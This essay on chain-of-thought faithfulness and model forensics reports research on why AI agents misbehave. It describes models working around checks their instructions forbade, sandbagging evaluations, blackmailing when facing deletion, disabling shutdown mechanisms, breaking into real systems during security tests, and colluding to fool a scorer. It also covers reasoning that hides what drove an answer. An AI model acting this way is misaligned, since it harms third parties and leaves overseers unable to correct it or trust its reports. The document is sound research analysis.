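Many models write their reasoning separately from a shorter answer for the user, and someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. In Young's study, words that referred to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that hints almost never appeared only in the answer. The gap could arise because an answer is a summary and leaves out most of the reasoning. This is a simpler explanation than Young's, which is that models suppress what they know.

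### What a missing hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model performs a vast number of calculations at once, and a few paragraphs can't describe them all. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models could use more computation to answer, they mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

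If a model weighs options A and B, and a hint it doesn't mention leads it to choose B, everything it writes about the options may be accurate, so it is fair to object to calling its reasoning false. But anyone who wants to know why the model chose B needs to know about the hint, because without it the model would have chosen A. The omission matters less to someone who is only checking whether the argument for B is good.

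An explanation that mentions the hint does not necessarily account for the model's output either. Barez and colleagues point out that the other steps in the reasoning may have had no effect, and that the explanation may omit other influences that nobody thought to test.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

Most of the hints in these studies are so simple that a model can use them without writing out any reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examines hints that a model can't use this way. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a hint to the answer. If a model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the hint.

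Some clues were themselves puzzles. In one, two colleagues discuss a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and one of them says that adding 4 to the original length gives the target answer. To use this clue, the model has to work out that 3 + 8 + 4 is 15. METR identified the clues that required a chain of thought by testing how well each model could solve each clue without one.

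In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model might have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps for working it out. This standard is looser than the hint test's. Suppose the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful because the steps are there, although the model's account of where they came from is false. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complicated clues. Their reasoning was a more reliable guide to the steps they had taken than to where those steps came from.

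METR also had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and guess whether there had been one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly left 96.2% of the others unflagged. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, which the models often failed to mention. Reasoning can therefore reveal a cause that it doesn't state, for example by reaching a difficult answer without enough work. But if a model used a clue in only one run out of a hundred, about four in five of the flagged runs would not have used one.

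METR's result fits Jia and Mu's finding that written steps matter more on hard tasks. But the conditions were unusual, because METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues. The result also applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there may be fewer of these each year. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of the tasks models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its model GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Gizmodo), which means that an observer can tell less about what the model is doing from its reasoning.

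### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes trace the calculations that produced an answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study described by Barez and colleagues, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including a claim that a cosine was 0.8, and arrived at 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and written 0.8 because that value led to 4.

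The written step may well have helped produce the answer here. If the researchers had replaced 0.8 with another number, the model might not have answered 4. The step could therefore pass a test like Jia and Mu's and still mislead the reader, because the hint determined the step's content. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* makes the more general point that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit information that mattered.

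In the same study, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, they found some features that worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and others that helped calculate the sum. An approximate total can be useful here, because a total near 96 that ends in 5 must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

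Unlike a chain of thought, this explanation came after the answer, so it played no part in producing 95. The model's training text presumably contains many descriptions of carrying the one and hardly any of the method it used. We would therefore expect it to describe carrying the one whichever method it had used, just as Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour by what seems plausible. Its explanation is almost no evidence of how it added the numbers.

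People often can't say how they did a sum either, but Barez and colleagues hold models to a higher standard, partly because training can teach a model to hide its aims, and partly because investigators may inspect a model in ways that would be wrong to impose on a person. Tracing a model's computation currently takes a lot of work, though, and Jia and Mu note that it covers only individual examples. It can show that the explanation of one sum was wrong, but not how often such explanations are wrong.

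### Models that describe themselves

Morris and colleagues had to infer people's preferences from their choices before they could check what people said about them. With a language model, researchers can create the preference by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues did this in 2025. They trained some models to make risky decisions and others to write insecure computer code. The models could later describe these tendencies, even though the questions put to them contained no examples.

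A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, or to write insecure code, can become harmful in unrelated ways, for example by giving dangerous advice. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers or insecure code, tested how harmful each model was, and asked it to rate its own harmfulness. Some of the questions were indirect, such as asking the model to reply in one language if it was harmless and another if it was harmful. They then fine-tuned each model again on correct answers or secure code.

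Before any fine-tuning, the models scored 0.07 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the worst of ten responses to each prompt, and rated their own harmfulness close to zero. After fine-tuning on 800 wrong trivia answers, they scored 0.71 and rated themselves at 0.62. Fine-tuning on insecure code had a smaller effect on both scores. Across all 15 versions of the models, the correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79.

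The models' self-ratings were therefore informative, but the models may not have produced them by introspection. Fine-tuning may have taught them both to behave like a harmful assistant and to describe themselves as one. Their training text includes many villains who do harm and also talk about themselves as villains, so a model that learns to imitate the conduct could easily pick up the talk as well. Harmful behaviour and self-ratings of harmfulness would then rise together because fine-tuning caused both, without the model examining its own behaviour.

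The second round of training gives some support to this explanation. In the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The smaller models especially remained more harmful than their ratings suggested. If the ratings came from introspection, they should have reflected how much of the harm remained. This evidence is not conclusive, because introspection can be inaccurate and the measure of harm covered only the worst responses.

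The models that learned to take risks raise the same problem. Training on hundreds of risky choices might give a model a preference for risk and, separately, a tendency to call itself bold. Its description would then be correct even though the preference didn't cause it. To find out whether the preference causes the description, researchers would need to change the preference in a way that could not also teach the model what to say about it, then see whether the description changed.

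In a 2024 study that Vaugrante and colleagues also cite, researchers trained models to predict their own future outputs. Success at this suggests that a model has information about its own tendencies. But a model might predict its answer to a question by working out the answer, just as the manager could predict that she would refuse a request by imagining someone making it, without knowing why she would refuse.

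Self-descriptions of this kind also concern how a model tends to behave, not what caused a particular output. A model might correctly report that it tends to choose risky options, and still have chosen a particular gamble because the question included a hint that a professor would choose it.

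## Testing why an AI agent misbehaved

An AI *agent* is a language model connected to tools, so that what it writes can run a program, change a file or send an email. Suppose a company discovers that one of its agents has deleted the code that monitors its agents. The agent may have done this to escape monitoring, to speed up a slow program after mistaking the code for clutter, or because it misread an instruction to tidy up.

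*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post by researchers who study such cases, explains that the company's response should depend on which of these happened. If the agent was confused, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them is probably enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive protection. The post calls the investigation of such cases *model forensics*. It counts a harmful act as misalignment if the agent knew it was going against what the user wanted, and as a mistake if the agent did not realise it was causing harm.

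The deletion looks the same in either case, just as a shopkeeper's honest prices look the same whether he cares about duty or trade. The post lists ten alarming cases in which a closer look suggested an innocent explanation. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception on the company's behalf. Anthropic's investigation suggested that the model had taken the claims for text planted to hijack it, which it had learned in training to ignore.

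Ten such cases do not show that alarming acts are usually innocent. Investigators have had hardly any confirmed cases of deliberate harm to test their methods on, so it is unclear how well those methods would detect one.

### Reading first, then rerunning

*Model Incrimination*, a conference paper, describes a two-step method. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought for ideas about why it acted as it did. They then change one feature of the situation, run the model again many times and see whether it acts differently. Nobody has an independent record of a model's motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between separate experiments.

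A chain of thought can leave out what produced an answer, but in this method it only has to suggest a hypothesis worth testing. Few people would have guessed that Opus 4.5 was treating the search results as an attack. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore argues that without readable reasoning, investigators would be stuck even with a machine that could answer any yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour, because they would not know what to ask.

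To rerun an incident, investigators need the full record of the session and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Any outside service the agent used may have changed since, so another language model may have to imitate its replies.

The post also proposes a way to test the investigators. Two agents each send money to an account whose address differs by one letter from a friend's. One agent has a secret instruction to pay the wrong account. The other pays the address in its records, which the researchers have altered. A good investigation should incriminate the first agent and clear the second. The researchers know in advance which agent is which, so they can check the investigators' conclusion, which nobody could do for the employee's theory about his manager.

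All this assumes that a model has motives. The post uses "motivation" to mean a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations, without claiming that such a factor resembles a human want.

### The blocked commit

The post illustrates the method with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Investigators asked it to set up an automatic check for a common kind of coding error and then commit one small file. The check had to run whenever someone tried to *commit* a change (record it in the project's history). The project already contained a great many of these errors, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or work around the check, which its instructions prohibited. It worked around the check in 13% of runs.

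The agent's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested that it was avoiding effort. If so, it should use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors to fix. As the investigators reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly.

Kimi might instead have thought it was not supposed to touch the old errors. This could also explain the falling rate, since fixing five errors looks more like part of a small job than fixing five hundred. The investigators therefore described the situation to Kimi as someone else's and asked what to do. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did.

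This second test is weaker than it looks, because Kimi can judge the same act differently depending on whose it is. In another experiment, it could cheat at a guessing game by reading a file that contained the answer. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked during its own run, but never when shown the run from outside. A model that advises others to fix the errors might therefore still reason, during its own task, that it doesn't need to.

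Avoiding effort is not necessarily misalignment in the post's sense, because Kimi might not have known that the user would object. The investigators reasoned that if Kimi had known, it would try to hide what it had done. They let it choose between showing a reviewer a narrow part of its work, which would leave out any workaround, and a broad part, which would include it. Kimi chose the narrow option no more often after using a workaround than after fixing the errors.

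Kimi might have avoided the narrow option because it suspected a test, didn't understand the choice, or was willing to cut corners but not to conceal them. The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but that this could easily be wrong. The caution is justified. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Kimi knew the user would object, and that a model that knew would reveal it in this test only 30% of the time. Seeing no sign should then lower the observer's estimate only to 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or 41%.

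### What a changed rate shows

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes experiments by Hopman and colleagues in which models that faced deletion sometimes blackmailed people. The prompt had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate in Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. In that model, much of the blackmail that had looked like a drive for self-preservation therefore depended on the instruction.

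The experimenters controlled the instruction, so the formula for the probability of necessity applies. The instruction was necessary for the blackmail in at least (0.86 − 0.18)/0.86, or 79%, of the cases where it occurred. This is better evidence than the employee will ever have about the missed lunch, but it doesn't identify the agent's motive, which was the original question.

At least three accounts of the motive predict the same fall. Opus 4.1 may have had something like a wish to survive, which it acted on because the instruction drew its attention to the threat. It may have read the instruction as a hint about what the user wanted it to do. Or it may have treated the prompt as the opening of a story and written what usually happens next in stories about threatened machines. Similarly, if the manager refused leave only after a colleague said "think what this will do to your bonus", we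 would learn that the remark mattered, but not whether she was greedy or thought the colleague was passing on an order from the director.

Investigators can separate these accounts by editing the prompt in a way that should change the blackmail rate by different amounts under each account. For example, they could keep the instruction but make clear that the deletion would not affect the model's goals. The blackmail rate should then fall more if the motive was self-preservation than if the model was following a hint. The post cites Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. This is evidence against a survival motive that works through the written reasoning, but a motive could also affect the action without working through those sentences.

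Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The models had also been instructed to finish the problems, and they could not do both. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

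This makes a strong drive for self-preservation unlikely, since a model with such a drive should have kept resisting shutdown after the instructions were clarified. A weak drive remains possible, because the new wording resolved the conflict between finishing the problems and allowing shutdown, but also made the order to allow shutdown more forceful. Letting the models finish the problems before the shutdown would remove the conflict without making the order more forceful. If a model still disabled the shutdown mechanism, the conflict could not explain why.

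### Did o3 misunderstand?

Researchers have argued about this kind of edit in the case of OpenAI's o3. In one test, a model has to answer mathematics questions and comes across a document saying that if it gets more than half of the arithmetic right, the developers will not release it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Some models then deliberately get answers wrong, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

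One group of researchers found confusion in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in this test about whether the user wanted a high score or a low one. They designed two edits to remove the confusion without telling the model to do its best. The first deleted a sentence about the developers wanting to see whether they could deploy the model, lengthened the document, and marked the passage about consequences as a note for developers. The second moved that passage into a change log, where it was listed as text the developers had removed so that models would not see it, although the policy still applied.

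R1 nearly stopped sandbagging with either edit. The investigators then got the same result with o3, and concluded that both models had misread what the user wanted. The second edit is an especially good test because it left the penalty for a high score in place, so a model that only wanted to avoid the penalty had as much reason to sandbag as before.

Another of their results fits the explanation less well. When they told R1 that the aim was an accurate picture of its maximum ability, it still sandbagged in 35% of runs, compared with 6% under a more thorough edit. If R1 had only been unsure what the user wanted, a plain statement should have reduced the sandbagging more. The investigators found that R1 often noted the statement and then found reasons not to act on it, apparently giving more weight to the document.

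*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, found that the model sandbagged when a high score would stop its release or make it lose knowledge, but showed no significant sandbagging when a high score had other consequences. One of the researchers behind that study objected to the investigators' conclusion about o3, arguing that if the model was treating the document as an instruction to do badly, it should have done so whatever the consequence. The investigators suggested that the sentence about deployment might explain the difference, because it clashed only with consequences that concerned deployment. The critic then produced results from prompts without that sentence, and o3 still sandbagged with several of them. The investigators accepted that this answered their point.

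The critic also objected more generally that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehaviour disappear, so an investigator who wants to say that a model was merely confused will usually find an edit that seems to prove it. Even a model trained to sandbag would probably stop under some change of wording. The objection is serious when investigators try dozens of edits and report the one that worked. It is weaker here because the investigators designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged.

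They nevertheless withdrew their strong wording about o3, saying that confusion was consistent with its behaviour in their own test but far from proven. They remained confident about R1. The critic claimed only that avoiding the consequences explained *some* of the sandbagging.

Both sets of results could be right about the same model if sandbagging requires both a consequence the model tends to avoid and enough ambiguity for it to treat a low score as acceptable. Either clearing up the ambiguity or changing the consequence would then stop the sandbagging. Similarly, a manager's refusal might require both a severe temperament and a missed lunch. To check this, researchers would have to vary the ambiguity and the consequence together in a single version of the test, because the two groups used somewhat different documents.

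### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its July 30 report on three of the incidents, the company said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation.

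In a later and longer assessment, Anthropic withdrew that claim, which had rested on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It now attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and to *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic reached these conclusions partly by returning to points in the original records, editing what the model had seen, and running the model again from there.

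| Model | Edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More evidence that the target was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went ahead as often as before (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the target was real | It never continued with its original plan |
| Opus 4.7 | More evidence that the target was real | It went ahead in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
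| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It went ahead in 23% of runs, mostly just reading information |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It stopped in every run, compared with 5.5% before |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. If it acted because it believed this, weakening the belief should have made it act less often, but only an unambiguous statement that they were real stopped it. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to continue in 22% of runs. The model could also recognise evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the incident.

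Opus 4.7 did something similar for a different reason. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, so its behavior changed a great deal in response to evidence about permission and not at all in response to evidence that the company was real. An observer with only the records of the two attacks could have attributed both to a mistaken belief in a simulation. When asked, Opus 4.7 usually said that it had permission. When then asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had none, so a single question could have corrected its mistake.

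The internal research model stopped of its own accord when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original stop may therefore have been luck rather than a sign that the model means no harm once it knows the facts. However, Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping at each step could still make the model likely to stop eventually if there are many steps.

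The reruns also suggest an explanation that involves hardly any motive. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of runs if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model continued the attack largely because it was already carrying it out. Each rerun began partway through the attack, so this tendency may have made the rates of misbehavior higher than they would be from a fresh start.

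Mythos 5's conduct is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines them. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but the model ignored evidence it could recognise. People who harm others by ignoring such evidence are usually called reckless, whether or not they knew they were doing harm. Anthropic was investigating its own product, which is a reason to treat its findings with caution, although its revised account is harsher than its first. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

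### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

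METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, though an obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and most of the work the agents coordinated before the attack was about deceiving the scorer. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help one another. This is closer to knowing misconduct than anything Anthropic established about Mythos 5.

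METR's conclusion rests almost entirely on reading what the agents wrote. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not change the scorer or the messages to test whether the agents would still attack. The agents' messages to one another are better evidence than answers to an investigator would be, because the agents were using them to organise their work. But the messages don't show whether the agents would have attacked for some other reason if they had already understood the scorer.

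The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to rely on AI agents to read them. METR warns that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The agents reading the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents under investigation had disguised, though METR found only small trials of such disguise. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need access to every model involved, the means to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and the ability to search training data for earlier examples.

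### Compared with investigating a person

Investigators can rerun a model with no memory of its previous attempts, and can even insert a belief into its reasoning, neither of which anyone could do with the manager.

A rerun can differ from the original event, though, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, and over thousands of steps small differences lead to quite different outcomes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites a study that treats this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an autonomous agent did. The reruns of the internal research model show how likely it was to stop, but not what made it stop in the original run.

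Investigators can also measure a model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in words. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although the model's accompanying reasoning did not question that they were simulated. This might mean that the model correctly represented its surroundings as real but wrote that they were simulated. But the tool's descriptions can contain invented details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

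Investigators would need to take the same care with an internal pattern that resembled an emotion. A pattern associated with fear might become active whenever a model faced deletion only because the text described a frightening situation. Even if the pattern worked like fear, investigators would have shown only that a possible cause was present. They would have to weaken the pattern and see whether the model blackmailed people less often, a test they couldn't run on a person because nobody can adjust a person's fear that precisely without changing anything else.

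Inferring someone's wants from their actions also requires assumptions about what they are likely to want. The employee can assume that managers get hungry, hold grudges and worry about deadlines, but it is unclear which such assumptions hold for a language model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that one part of a model might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it, so there may be no single motive to find. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

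The model may also recognise a test. People who know they are being watched usually behave better, and an investigator could try to allow for that, but models can also behave worse. The post cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Google's Gemini models recognised that a test was meant to detect a particular bad action and deliberately took that action. Another investigation found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences.

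Anthropic rebuilt the conditions of its incidents as a simulation to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same claim on the real internet, so a model's harmless-looking explanation in a test does not establish what it would do outside one.
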